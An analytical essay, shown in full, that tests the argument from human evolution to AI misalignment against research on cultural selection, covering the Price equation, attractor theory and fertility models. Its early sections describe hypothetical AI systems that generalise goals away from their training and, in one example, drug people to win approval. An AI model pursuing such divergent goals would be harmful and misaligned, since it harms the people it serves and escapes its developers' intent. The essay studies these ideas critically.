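# Cultural selection and the argument from human evolution to AI

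## What does it mean to say that human culture escaped natural selection?

Cultural evolution is change over time in what members of a population learn from one another, such as languages, tools, recipes, laws and religions. Researchers who study it borrow much of their theory from biology because ideas resemble genes in a few ways. They exist in different versions, they pass from person to person, and some versions spread faster than others.

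Some researchers who fear advanced AI treat human history as a warning. They say natural selection shaped humans only to spread their genes, and humans then built a civilisation that pursues other things. In short, human culture "escaped" natural selection. That claim can mean at least three things, and the warning about AI depends on only part of what it can mean.

### Selection, fitness and culture

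Selection, in the broad sense, is any process in which variants of something pass from one holder to the next and spread at different rates because of how they differ. In genetic selection, which is what "natural selection" usually means, the variants are genes, and they spread at different rates because they affect survival and reproduction. Suppose some people in a population of foragers enjoy sweet things a little more than others do, and the difference is partly genetic. Those with the stronger taste eat more ripe fruit, survive more lean seasons and leave more children, who inherit the taste. After enough generations, nearly everyone has it.

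Survival counts in natural selection only so far as it leads to reproduction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, gives an example in his essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). Steel skin is no advantage to an animal that ends up with one per cent less reproductive capacity.

Inclusive genetic fitness is an individual's effect on the spread of its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. A child or a sister counts one half, because any variation in a person's genome has a 50 per cent chance of appearing in theirs, and a niece or nephew counts one quarter. Only variation within the species matters. Chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of our genes, as Yudkowsky notes, but those shared genes don't count. Suppose a gene leads a woman to have one fewer child so that she can help her sister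 raise three more than she otherwise would. On average, the gene loses half a copy and gains three quarters, so it spreads, other things being equal.

Culture here means information that people acquire from one another by teaching, imitation and talk. A child can learn to bake from a neighbour, for example, without any genes passing between them. A cultural variant is one version of such information, such as a particular bread recipe or a rule about whom to marry. Cultural selection occurs when variants spread at different rates because people learn and keep some more often than others. It fits the broad definition of selection, which does not require DNA.

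### Gradient descent and learned optimisers

The AI half of the comparison is about how developers train a model. A modern AI model consists largely of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. Gradient descent adjusts these parameters in small steps to reduce the model's measured error.

A training step can be shown with a model that predicts an output by multiplying its input by a single parameter, *w*. If *w* is 2, the input is 3 and the correct answer is 9, the model predicts 6, and the squared error is 9. A slightly larger *w* would reduce the error, so the procedure raises *w*, say to 2.18. The model then predicts 6.54, and the squared error falls to about 6.05. Real training adjusts every parameter at once in this way, using enormous quantities of text, and nobody chooses the final values by hand.

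Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, see a similarity between natural selection and gradient descent. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe both as optimisers that "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior", without any understanding of what is being shaped.

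An optimisation process may nevertheless produce a learned optimiser, a system that itself searches for ways to reach goals. Its goals may differ from the measure used to produce it. Suppose a program is trained to find the exit of a maze, and in every training maze the exit is a green door. The program might learn to search for exits or for green doors, and its training score would be the same either way. The difference would show only in a maze with, for example, a green cupboard. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons for expecting disaster from advanced AI, Yudkowsky makes the general point that training hard on an exact measure does not by itself make a system represent that measure internally and pursue it in new surroundings. His evidence is the human case, the only one in which he thinks an outer optimisation process has produced a general intelligence.

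### The argument from evolution to AI

The argument starts with how animals came to want things. Early animals could not foresee that a child who eats fat now will live through the winter. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky explains that the genes that spread were genes for brains that found fat rewarding. The reward was tied directly to eating and only indirectly to reproduction. Sex, alliances and caring for siblings became rewarding in the same way. When brains capable of planning appeared, they planned how to get more of these existing rewards, because this took a much smaller genetic change than rebuilding all their motives around the single abstract goal of fitness. Yudkowsky grants that a creature could in principle eat, mate and explore purely because it calculated that doing so would increase its fitness, but he thinks genetic selection had no quick way to produce one.

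Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) discusses what happened when humans became good at planning. Apes ate because they were hungry, and could not have eaten for the sake of their genes because they could not reason about genes. Humans eventually could, but they kept their old motives. "Instead, they invent condoms", Soares writes, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food and told them to calculate fitness by hand. Their abilities did carry over to new problems. People reached the Moon without many generations of selection for skill at rocket engineering.

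Soares expects AI to follow the same course, and calls the predicted stage a "sharp left turn" (how suddenly humans gained their abilities is a separate dispute). He imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains its systems in games and simulations. It teaches them to pursue objectives given in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to answer moral dilemmas correctly. The training works, and the staff conclude that alignment is easy, meaning that it is easy to make a system pursue what its makers intend. Then the system becomes competent in situations far outside its training, where it keeps its skills but no longer behaves well.

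Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that training corrects false beliefs because they produce wrong predictions. A goal that matches the training measure on every case tested, but departs from it elsewhere, produces no error for training to correct. Soares describes accurate and useful ways of thinking as a basin that many kinds of training push a system towards, but says they don't determine the system's goals.

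Yudkowsky roughly estimates that farming began about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year period of fast human development, and he says even farming did not immediately separate human behaviour from reproductive success. In his account, that happened later, when contraception and many other things appeared in a burst that was very fast relative to genetic selection. He also counts culture among the reasons human motives stopped matching fitness, since by then humans had "started being programmed a lot more by cultural evolution".

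The 2025 book makes the same case for a general readership in the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For". *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a post that proposes revising the comparison, describes this as the authors' primary argument that alignment methods based on gradient descent must fail. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) recounts its central example. People with a taste for sugar found more energy-rich food and survived. Their descendants, who have far more control over what they eat, invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. The parallel worry is that an AI that learned from human expressions of approval could later, with more power over its surroundings, find that drugging people is the best way to get those expressions.

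Plenty of people do want children, which is an obvious objection to the claim that human culture escaped natural selection. Yudkowsky and Soares answer it online in *A lot of people want kids*. They point out that people compete much harder for promotions and university places than for chances to donate to sperm banks, which have to pay their donors, and that most tyrants did not use their power to father thousands of children. They then imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, leaves the child's personality unchanged and makes the child immune to all illness. They expect that parents would be delighted with it once they were sure it was safe. If so, parents care about their children, and DNA was only ever the means of having them. By the same reasoning, an AI system that cared about friendliness the way humans care about genetic fitness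 would sooner or later invent something that did to friendliness what birth control does to reproduction.

None of this requires gradient descent and genetic selection to be alike in detail, and Yudkowsky and Soares list some differences. Everything selection on human ancestors achieved had to fit into about 3 billion DNA bases, or roughly 750 megabytes. Under that constraint, they suggest, genes that made people real friends were a compact way to make them look like good friends. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly and can store a vast number of conversational patterns, so it needs such shortcuts less. They see this as another reason to doubt that training will reproduce human kindness.

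### Three claims in one word

Someone who sums all this up by saying that humans, or human culture, escaped natural selection could be asserting any of the following:

- (a) Individual human beings do not aim at genetic fitness.
- (b) Genetic selection no longer steers what humanity does.
- (c) Nothing selects what humanity does.

Claim (a) is about people's aims. Condoms, sperm banks and the DNA-free child are all evidence for it, and Soares and Yudkowsky argue for it at length. But "escape" is an odd word for it, since the claim has always been true. Beavers do not aim at genetic fitness either. They build dams because beavers that did so left more descendants, and genetic selection governs their history without their knowing about it. So claim (a) could be true of everyone alive even if genetic selection still decided the whole course of human affairs. Humans differ from beavers in that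 some of them now understand genetic fitness and still do not pursue it.

Claim (b) is about outcomes across populations and over time. A stronger, popular version is that genetic selection has stopped acting on people altogether. Broadcaster David Attenborough told the *Guardian* that humans "have put a halt to natural selection", and anthropologist Holly Dunsworth wrote a rebuttal, *We are not the boss of natural selection. It is unpwnable*. A 2012 Project Syndicate commentary, *Human Change We Can Believe In*, supports the researchers who find that selection continues. Their evidence includes centuries of church and national health registries, and according to the commentary, effects can show within a few generations.

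Claim (b) can still be true despite that evidence, because it concerns what steers cultural change. A gene may be growing more common in a country without its spread having shaped the country's railways or parliaments. Yudkowsky's own version is weaker still and concerns speed. He writes in *Thou Art Godshatter* that another billion years of natural selection might produce creatures that reason directly about fitness, if intelligent beings were foolish enough to let it continue. He mentions a novel, *The Mote in God's Eye*, in which something like this has happened to a species. On this view, genetic selection has lost its influence for now but could regain it.

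Claim (c) goes much further, and the word "escape" encourages it by suggesting that whatever escaped is now free. Yudkowsky and Soares do not hold this claim. In another of their supplements, *Human Values Are Contingent*, they write that any explanation of a person's values will involve facts about "which ideas are most viral". Their example is the belief that one God made all human beings. It sent Christians abroad as missionaries, which helped Christianity survive and reproduce, and it later played a part in ending most slavery. This describes cultural selection, although they do not use the term. The economist Robin Hanson, in a review titled *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), suspects them of treating culture as minor compared with DNA, but in this passage, at least, they give culture a substantial role.

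The argument about AI requires claim (a), because it predicts that a trained system will not aim at the measure that shaped it. It also requires a limited form of (b), that genetic selection was too slow to bring human motives back into line before people had the technology to satisfy them in other ways. Similarly, further training must fail to correct an AI before the AI can act on its own aims. The argument does not depend on claim (c).

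If cultural selection operates at all, (c) is false as it stands, because something selects among the practices that make up a civilisation. The effect on (b) depends on which practices it spreads. If it spreads practices quickly and regardless of their effect on reproduction, that would help explain how genetic selection lost its influence. If it mostly spreads practices that keep people alive and fertile, human behaviour would be closer to maximising genetic fitness than the story of condoms and sucralose implies.

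Claim (a) is barely affected in either case. Cultural selection may explain why one person wants salvation and another a professorship, but neither desire is for more copies of one's genes. Even a religion that commands large families only tells its followers to have children, and a DNA-free child would satisfy that command. A popular doctrine that told people to multiply their own DNA would be an exception. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a handful of people may already care about spreading their genes, though they suspect that some of them mainly want to beat the competition.

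## Does culture itself undergo selection?

Selection can act on human practices only if they meet three conditions that the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970, none of which involves genes. The members of a population must differ, they must tend to pass their features on to their successors, and some must leave more successors than others because of their differences. Where all three conditions hold, the features that bring more successors become more common.

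### Lewontin's conditions applied to culture

Nobody doubts that cultural variants differ, and there is a good case for the other two conditions. In *Is Human Cultural Evolution Darwinian?* (2004), Alex Mesoudi, Andrew Whiten and Kevin Laland looked for cultural counterparts to the kinds of evidence Darwin had assembled in *On the Origin of Species*. They found variation, competition, inheritance and the gradual accumulation of changes, and they thought their case was as strong as Darwin's.

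Inheritance is hard to establish from resemblance alone. Suppose the bakers of a town use one of two recipes, one for a sour loaf and one for a plain loaf, and the apprentices of sour bakers mostly become sour bakers. They may have copied their masters, or they may just buy the same flour, which suits sour dough. The recipes are inherited only if an apprentice who goes to a master with the other recipe tends to end up using that one. Much of culture is clearly inherited in this sense. For example, a child adopted into a Portuguese-speaking family grows up speaking Portuguese.

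A difference in success must also have the right cause to count as selection. If every apprentice picked a master by drawing lots, one recipe would still eventually take over a small town by luck. Researchers call this cultural drift rather than selection. Better evidence for selection comes from cases where learners visibly prefer some sources or contents to others. Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, cites a field study in Fiji, where people prefer to learn which foods to avoid in pregnancy from their mothers and from prestigious older women. He also cites a historical analysis of the board game Go, where opening moves spread because players copied them from successful players.

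So at least some culture meets all three conditions. Researchers disagree about how much cultural change selection explains, and about whether the word "Darwinian" fits the rest.

### The forces that change a culture

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson adapted the mathematics of population genetics to culture in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). They distinguished several forces that can change what a population believes and does, and the town of bakers can illustrate each.

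Natural selection acts on cultural variants through their effects on the lives of the people who hold them. If sour bread keeps longer, fewer sour bakers go hungry or bankrupt, so more of them remain to take on apprentices. The sour recipe can spread this way even if no apprentice prefers it.

In biased copying, the learner chooses what or whom to copy. Apprentices may taste both loaves and learn to make the one they like, which is a content bias. They may copy whoever bakes for the mayor, which is a prestige bias. Or they may copy what most bakers do, a majority bias that researchers call conformity.

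In guided variation, by contrast, each apprentice copies a master at random and then experiments with the recipe for years. Most of them find that a little more salt improves it, and they teach the saltier version. The town's bread gets saltier even though no baker's recipe attracted more learners than any other.

Boyd and Richerson prefer to call biased copying "transmission bias" rather than "selection". Mesoudi thinks that choosing whom or what to copy should be called selection, and it fits the broad definition. He counts guided variation as transformation, because the change happens inside each learner and would happen even if everyone had the same number of pupils.

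Prestige is an awkward case. When people copy a baker who is famous for his recipe, the recipe spreads because of its own qualities. But if he is famous for his singing, the recipe spreads only because it is his, much as a harmless gene may spread because it sits beside a useful one. Conformity is also awkward, because it favours whichever variant is already common, whatever its merits. Variants still spread at different rates because of a difference between them, namely how common they are, and biologists recognise this kind of selection in genes too.

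### The Price equation

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that separates change due to selection from change that happens during transmission:

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*W* + E(*w* × *dz*)/*W*

Here *z* is a person's value for some trait. For a practice, *z* can be 1 if the person has it and 0 if not. In genetics, *w* is a person's number of offspring, but the algebra doesn't require births, so *w* can also be the number of people who learn from that person. *W* is the average of *w*, and *dz* is the difference between a person's trait and the average trait of their learners. E is an average over everyone. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when people with a high *z* tend to have a high *w*.

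The equation follows from the next generation's average trait, which is E(*w* × (*z* + *dz*))/*W* because each person counts in proportion to their number of learners. Subtracting the present average, E(*z*), turns the part containing E(*w* × *z*) into the covariance divided by *W*, by the definition of covariance, and leaves E(*w* × *dz*)/*W* as the other term.

Suppose a town has 100 people and 50 of them bake the sour loaf. Sour bakers have 1.2 learners each on average and the others have 0.8, so *W* is 1. The average of *w* × *z* is 0.6, and the product of their separate averages is 0.5. The covariance is the difference, +0.10, and because *W* is 1, the selection term is also +0.10.

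If a tenth of the sour bakers' learners give the practice up, *dz* is −0.1 for each sour baker and *w* × *dz* is −0.12. Sour bakers make up half the town, so the transmission term is −0.06. The share of sour bakers rises from 0.50 to 0.54, even if everyone in the town has the same number of children. A head count gives the same answer, since the 50 sour bakers have 60 learners and 6 of them lapse, leaving 54.

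If the rates stay the same, the practice spreads more and more slowly until it settles at 70 per cent of the town, where the losses in transmission cancel the advantage in learners. If a third of learners lapsed instead of a tenth, the practice would die out despite attracting 50 per cent more learners than its rival.

Guided variation can raise the share without any selection. If every person has exactly one learner, and a tenth of the plain bakers' learners discover the sour method for themselves, the covariance is zero and the transmission term is +0.05. The share rises to 0.55, which is more than selection and lapses together produced in the first example.

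The equation separates selection from transformation less cleanly than these sums make it appear. The covariance is calculated from what happened, so it includes chance differences in the number of learners as well as differences the practice caused. Mesoudi, crediting the biologist Franjo Weissing, adds that the transmission term can include more than transformation. If the trait *z* is fitness itself, the selection term is a variance, which cannot be negative. But the average fitness of a real population sometimes falls, for instance when its surroundings change, and that fall has to appear in the transmission term even though no individual has transformed anything. For this reason Mesoudi builds his own models without relying on the equation.

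Claire El Mouden, Jean-Baptiste André, Olivier Morin and Daniel Nettle used the Price equation to work out what a Darwinian account of culture would commit people to, in *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour* (2014). Selection on culture favours traits with high cultural fitness, the average number of learners who take up a variant from each person who holds it, which is separate from genetic fitness. The same practice can covary positively with fitness, *w*, when *w* counts learners and negatively when *w* counts children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* notes that this becomes possible once people learn from someone other than their parents.

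They then derive that whenever the two kinds of fitness are not perfectly aligned, genetic selection favours minds that resist practices leaving them with fewer offspring, while cultural selection still favours practices that gain learners. They call this antagonistic coevolution, and it resembles the contest between a parasite and its host.

They also conclude that change without selection matters much more for culture than for genes. Cells copy DNA so accurately that geneticists can often ignore the transmission term, but people usually change the recipes they learn. In the baking example, losing a tenth of learners canceled more than half of the gain from selection, and a tenth is a modest loss for something people have to learn from one another.

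### Reconstruction instead of copying

Dan Sperber, a French anthropologist and cognitive scientist, thinks this feature of culture requires changing the whole approach. He argues that people usually reconstruct ideas instead of copying them. For example, a student who sees a spelling mistake on the lecturer's board writes the correct spelling in her notes because she already knows it. Her notes resemble other students' notes because they all corrected the mistake in the same way.

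Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, give the example of a child learning the word "dog". She can imitate the sound but not the meaning, because nobody can observe a meaning. Someone says "what a nice dog" near a terrier, and she has to infer that the word covers spaniels but not cats. Similarly, when a child learns "red", her perception pulls her towards a typical red that nearly everyone shares, rather than the average of the reds people have pointed out to her. Perception provides no such typical shade for words like "crimson" and "indigo", and people's ideas of them vary more.

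When many people make similar changes to what they learn, their versions converge on certain forms, which Sperber and his colleagues call attractors. The result looks like faithful inheritance. A folk tale may stay recognisable for centuries even though no teller repeats another's words, because each teller reconstructs it in a similar way.

In the *Origin*, Darwin could infer from the stability of species that some reliable mechanism of heredity existed, even though he did not know how it worked. Defenders of cultural selection have reasoned likewise from the stability of traditions. Claidière and colleagues object that cultural transmission is less mysterious than heredity was to Darwin. Much of it happens in plain view, through talking, showing and remembering. Psychologists have studied all of these and found a mixture of preservation and reconstruction, so a stable tradition is weak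 evidence of accurate copying.

Their worked example is the word "data", which English speakers borrowed from Latin and pronounce either "dar-ta" or "day-ta". In their imagined population, each utterance leads to five later ones with the same pronunciation. Each "dar-ta" also leads to four utterances of "day-ta", because learners shift towards a sound that fits English better, while each "day-ta" leads to only 0.1 of "dar-ta". "Day-ta" starts as one utterance in a thousand and settles at 86 per cent after 40 steps.

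Neither form is better at reproducing itself, so if learners never switched, "day-ta" would remain at one in a thousand forever. The Price equation shows this even more clearly if each new utterance is credited to the one that prompted it. Each "dar-ta" then has 9 successors and each "day-ta" only 5.1, so the selection term works against "day-ta" throughout, and the form spreads entirely through transformation.

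The numbers are invented, and the authors present their method as a sketch. It proves that a variant can come to dominate a culture even while selection, in the ordinary sense, works against it, but it cannot show how often this happens. Claidière and colleagues say that the balance between copying and reconstruction is an empirical question, to be settled case by case, and they accept that treating culture as if people copied it has been a useful simplification.

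### Selection on blurred copies

Joseph Henrich, Boyd and Richerson answered several objections of this kind in *Five Misunderstandings About Cultural Evolution* (2008). They deny that selection requires discrete, accurately copied units. Even if ideas blend and people make mistakes in copying them, selection may still push a population steadily in one direction.

Selection can act on culture even when learners blend what they copy, as long as they also make errors. Suppose each apprentice baker uses the average of the amounts of salt in two randomly chosen masters' recipes. Without errors, the variance in salt among bakers would halve every generation. Less than a thousandth of it would remain after ten generations, leaving almost no variation for selection to act on. But apprentices also misremember. If their random errors add a variance *e* in each generation, the total variance *V* settles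 where *V* = *V*/2 + *e*, that is, at 2*e*. Since errors in both directions cancel out, they don't change the average, so a preference for saltier bread can still make the town's bread saltier.

Random error, then, is not much of a problem. Sperber's point concerns errors that lean in one direction, which do not cancel out. Henrich and Boyd (2002) had already modelled this case and, as Mesoudi summarises it, found the surprising result that the stronger the pull of attractors, the more selection determines the final outcome.

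The reason is easiest to see with two attractors. Suppose nobody likes half-sour bread, so every apprentice ends up baking either a clearly sour loaf or a clearly plain one. Attraction then produces two distinct types of baker, much as if recipes were genes, and selection determines which type spreads, even if the preference in copying is small. If each sour baker attracts 5 per cent more learners than each plain baker, sour bakers grow from 1 per cent of the town's bakers to half in about 95 rounds of learning.

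Selection can work this way only if there is more than one attractor to select between and learners rarely jump from one to another. In the "data" example, 4 of every 9 successors of "dar-ta" switch to the other form, which is too many for a slight copying advantage to overcome. Henrich and Boyd's result therefore shows that selection can act on some kinds of culture, but it doesn't undermine Sperber's account of others.

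### Telling the two processes apart

A variant can become more common through either selection or biased transformation, so its spread alone doesn't show which process is responsible. Mesoudi simulated a population in which everyone has a score between 0 and 100 for some trait, starting at about 10. In each round, newcomers replace everyone. With some probability a newcomer copies the person with the highest score, and otherwise copies someone at random. The newcomer then changes the score by a random amount, which the simulation can skew upwards to represent biased transformation. Selective copying and skewed changes each take the population to the top of the scale on their own.

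He uses this result to criticise researchers on both sides. One study attributed the spread of regular past-tense verbs to selection but showed only that they had spread. Another found that portraits increasingly showed sitters looking directly at the viewer, and attributed this to artists transforming what they had learned. Selection could equally explain the trend, if novices preferred to copy painters whose sitters looked at the viewer.

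The shape of the curve might have helped distinguish selective copying from transformation. In the simulation, selective copying starts slowly, speeds up and levels off in an S-shape, while transformation rises quickly from the start. Henrich argued in 2001 that the S-shaped curves common in studies of new technologies point to selective copying. Later models produced the same shape without selective copying, by letting individuals differ in how strongly they transform a trait. Nichols, Charbonneau and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural evolution*, a review of the field's theoretical problems, also report the philosopher Tim Lewens's criticism that Henrich contrasted social learning with learning from the environment but defined the environment to include the social environment, so the two overlapped.

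The overlap may not be just a mistake. Sperber and Claidière (2008) argue in *Defining and explaining culture* that information runs along a continuum from more individual to more cultural. For example, an apprentice who tastes a rival's loaf and then works out how to make it has learned partly from someone else and partly alone.

Population size is a more promising way to tell selection from transformation. In Mesoudi's simulation, selective copying works faster in larger populations, because the best of a thousand attempts is usually better than the best of ten. Transformation happens inside individuals, so extra people make no difference to it. Some studies find that larger populations have more complex technology, while a study of folk tales found no such effect. Mesoudi suggests treating this difference as a sign that selection shapes technology and transformation shapes stories. The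 evidence on technology is disputed, though, partly because past population sizes are hard to estimate.

The most persuasive evidence he discusses comes from particular objects. The sound holes of violins and their ancestors changed from circles in the tenth century to f-shapes in the eighteenth, which greatly improved the sound. Researchers measured the changes and found them small enough to be accidents of craftsmanship. Makers apparently copied the instruments that happened to sound better, without knowing why. In the early nineteenth century two makers, Savart and Chanot, used the science of their day to design violins well outside the usual range, and these sounded worse than the standard ones.

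Small deliberate improvements could leave a similar record, so the measurements alone don't rule out guided variation. But the acoustics of a violin are hard to work out, and the failures of Savart and Chanot suggest that deliberate design could not solve the problem. If so, selective copying produced a design that no individual could have worked out.

Bloodletting, by contrast, appeared in many separate societies even though it generally did patients no good, so a preference for effective treatments can't explain it. In experiments, people remembered stories about bloodletting better than matching stories about other therapies. When people passed on a story about an accidental cut, it sometimes turned into a story about bloodletting. Mesoudi takes this as support for transformation, but he wants experiments across many societies before anyone treats such a tendency as universal.

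He also warns against equating psychology with transformation. In one study of urban legends, people made the stories more disgusting and also preferred to pass on the disgusting ones, so disgust drove both transformation and selection.

He proposes that selection matters most where good solutions are hard to discover, as in science, complex technology and political institutions, and that transformation matters most where people would arrive at the same thing anyway, as in folk medicine and stories. A second simulation, with several groups, fits this proposal. When only transformation operated, every group ended up with the same intuitive practice, and occasional better ones died out. When only selective copying operated, groups built up improvements along different lines, and adding a little migration between groups led all of them to the best solution. The simulation assumed one intuitive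 practice and several better ones that could be improved step by step, so it illustrates the proposal more than it tests it.

### Is any of this natural selection?

The psychologist Liane Gabora rejects the selection framework altogether. In her preprint *Why Culture Isn't Darwinian* (2025), she accepts that culture evolves, in the sense that it accumulates useful changes without limit, but denies that natural selection can explain this. She says natural selection requires random variation, discrete units that compete and are copied accurately, and inheritance from parents rather than the sideways spread of acquired traits.

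The last requirement is central to her case. You could inherit genes for bone repair even if they never switched on in your parents, but you would not inherit skiing from parents who never taught you to ski. In *Five clarifications about cultural evolution* (2013), her response to Henrich, Boyd and Richerson, she traces this difference to the two ways cells use DNA. They read it to build a body, and they copy it without reading it to make the next generation. A scar changes the body but not the copy. Culture has nothing that corresponds to the unread copy, so changes made during life pass directly to learners.

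She argues that Darwin's theory explained how change could build up even though organisms do not pass on the traits they acquire. Culture doesn't need that explanation, in her view, because acquired changes can be passed on, so once one teapot had a handle, all teapots could have one.

This argument has two problems. First, Lewontin's conditions require successors to resemble their sources but don't specify how the resemblance arises, so they allow acquired traits and sideways transmission. Second, as Mesoudi points out, Darwin himself believed that offspring inherit the effects of use and disuse, and he gave this a large part in evolution. Excluding the idea from Darwinism is therefore strange, although most biologists later abandoned it.

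Mark Madsen and Carl Lipo, commenting on one of Gabora's earlier articles, objected that natural selection works well in many organisms that do not seal off their hereditary material from the rest of the body. Gabora (2013), in *Reply to Commentaries on 'An Evolutionary Framework for Cultural Change'*, answers that such organisms evolve by communal exchange rather than natural selection. She cites an estimate that as few as 1 per cent of species evolve along a branching Darwinian tree, while the others form networks. This counts heavily against her argument, because bacteria routinely pass genes to one another, and the spread of antibiotic resistance among them is a textbook example of natural selection. A definition of natural selection that puts this example in doubt is very different from the one biologists usually use.

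*An Evolutionary Framework for Culture* (2012) presents her own theory. It draws on accounts of the origin of life in which early cells shared their contents before accurate self-copying existed. Similarly, she thinks people exchange parts of their worldviews and adapt them creatively to new situations. Kauffman (2014) agrees with her in *A Holistic, Non-algorithmic View of Cultural Evolution*. He calls the Darwinian account of culture trivial because people constantly find new uses for ideas and combine them in ways that no theory of selection predicts.

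He is right about novelty. The Price equation starts with variants that already exist, and it can't predict that someone will put a handle on a pot. The theory of natural selection doesn't predict particular mutations either, but it still explains a good deal in biology. After the first handle, potters still had to decide whether to copy it. If they preferred pots that didn't burn their fingers, and learned from the potters who made them, handles spread through selection. If every potter who had seen a handle added handles from then on, handles spread mostly through transformation.

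The most important part of Gabora's objection therefore concerns the size of the transmission term. This term can be large when learners pass on what they have changed during their lives, and El Mouden and her co-authors agree that it often is. Gabora seems to regard randomness as less important. *Why Cognitive Science is Needed for a Viable Theoretical Framework* (2018) calls it the weaker argument, and Henrich, Boyd and Richerson had already replied that selection can operate on variation from any source, including variation that people produce deliberately.

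### What remains if the critics are right

Claidière and colleagues keep selection as a special case of attraction, in which a variant owes its frequency mostly to producing more of its own kind. They want researchers to ask how much of any particular change is due to selection. They expect selection to account for more of the change in the sounds of words than in their meanings, and for less of the change in newly borrowed words like "data" than in native ones.

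If reconstruction dominates nearly everywhere, selection still occurs when people choose between a few available forms, but it doesn't explain why those forms exist or why culture so often suits its users. Shared human psychology would explain much of that. For example, fishermen who imagine how a hook will behave in a fish's mouth can design a good one without copying the best of a thousand hooks.

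Researchers have done surprisingly little to measure cultural selection. In *Hanging On To The Edges* (2017), Nettle, one of El Mouden's co-authors, describes his enthusiasm for Darwinian theories of culture as a relationship going sour, and remarks that after some forty years, journals of sociology, politics and history are not full of calculations of cultural fitness. The models show that selection can steer a culture, and examples like violin holes and Go openings suggest that it sometimes does. For most practices, including most religions and political institutions, nobody has estimated the two terms of the Price equation.

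Claim (c), that nothing selects what humanity does, is false if even the best-documented cases of cultural selection hold up. If the critics are right about the rest, much of human culture is not under selection, but it would still drift towards whatever human minds find easy to remember, plausible or appealing. Past genetic selection shaped those minds and so would still influence which ideas people end up with. Claim (b), that genetic selection no longer steers humanity, would then need qualifying.

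## What spreads when ideas are selected for being passed on?

Whether cultural selection favours habits that help people have children depends mostly on whom people learn from. If children learned habits only from their parents, a habit would spread only if the people who had it left more surviving children than others did, so cultural and genetic selection would favour the same habits.

Researchers call learning from parents vertical transmission, learning from one's own generation horizontal transmission, and learning from other elders, such as teachers and priests, oblique transmission. Horizontal and oblique transmission can spread an idea even if the people who hold it have few or no children. Nuns have no children, for example, but convents have lasted for centuries by recruiting other people's daughters.

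The biologist Richard Dawkins gave this idea its best-known form in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He argued that a gene can spread because it promotes its own copying, even at some cost to the animal carrying it, and then applied the argument to units of culture, which he named memes. Hofhuis and Boudry (2019), in *'Viral' Hunts?*, quote his suggestion that a cultural trait may have evolved as it has "simply because it is advantageous to itself". Traits don't have interests; Dawkins meant that a trait good at getting people to pass it on will become common, whatever else it does to them. Many researchers now avoid the word "meme", and critics complain that it only redescribes what historians and sociologists already knew, but the underlying point doesn't depend on the word.

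### When a costly habit can spread

Suppose people with a habit have a fraction *s* fewer surviving children than people without it. Children start out with their parents' habits. Then each person without the habit adopts it with probability *b* times the share of people who have it.

Suppose 10 people in a population of 1,000 have the habit, *s* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.4. If everyone else just replaces themselves, the 10 holders leave 8 children, who make up 0.8 per cent of the new generation. Each of the others in that generation has a 0.32 per cent chance of picking up the habit, which adds about 3 people. The habit now has slightly more than 11 holders, although the original 10 had 20 per cent fewer children than other people.

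While the habit is rare, its share is multiplied by (1 − *s*)(1 + *b*) in each generation, which here is 0.8 × 1.4, or 1.12. The habit spreads if this factor is above 1, so *b* must exceed *s*/(1 − *s*). With *s* at 0.2, *b* must exceed 0.25, which means winning over more than one outsider for every four holders. If people learn only from their parents, *b* is zero, and the habit dies out if it reduces the number of children its holders have at all.

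In this example the habit spreads until almost everyone has it. The few who don't have it have 25 per cent more children than the rest, but 40 per cent of those children take up the habit, so their share of the population falls by a quarter each generation. If the pull is weaker, with *b* at 0.22, a rare habit dies out, but one that more than 60 per cent of people already have takes over. Something else, such as a rise in the cost of raising children, could therefore make a habit common, and copying could keep it common after the cost had fallen.

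In the model, though, the habit spreads slowly. With *b* at 0.4, it takes 37 generations, or roughly a thousand years, to go from 1 per cent of the population to half. Real birth rates fell much faster, dropping by more than half in the developed world between the 1850s and the early 1900s, according to the Royal Society's *A fertile future?* (2014). For the habit to reach half the population in three generations, each holder would have to win over at least three or four outsiders. Schools and newspapers might make that possible. Otherwise, many people must have changed their habits for reasons of their own.

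Wodarz, Stipp and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary dynamics of culturally transmitted, fertility-reducing traits*, worked out a fuller model of this kind, in which slow reproduction spreads through a population like an infection. As in an epidemic, it can spread from a few people only if a quantity called *R*₀ is above 1. In their simplest version,

*R*₀ = *β*(1 − *d*/*f*) / (*d*(1 − *r*/*f*))

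Here *β* is the net rate at which fast reproducers become slow ones, *d* is the death rate, and *f* and *r* are the birth rates of fast and slow reproducers. Suppose *f* is 0.08, *r* is 0.064 and *β* is 0.01, so that slow reproducers again have a birth rate 20 per cent lower. *R*₀ is about 0.4 with a death rate of 0.05, so the habit fails to spread, but it is about 9.4 with a death rate of 0.005, so the habit spreads easily.

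Lower death rates help slow reproduction spread because they make the population crowded. Crowding leaves little room for extra births, so fast reproducers gain ground more slowly, while people keep copying each other at the same pace. This might explain why death rates usually fall before birth rates do. The explanation works only if crowding limits growth and slow reproducers have more influence than fast ones, and Wodarz and his co-authors admit that nobody understands that influence well. In one simulation, the average birth rate halved within two to three generations, but they had chosen the settings to produce roughly that speed. When they let people learn only from their parents, the fast reproducers always won.

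Antagonistic coevolution could make people more resistant to such habits, but only over many generations.

### Why families became small

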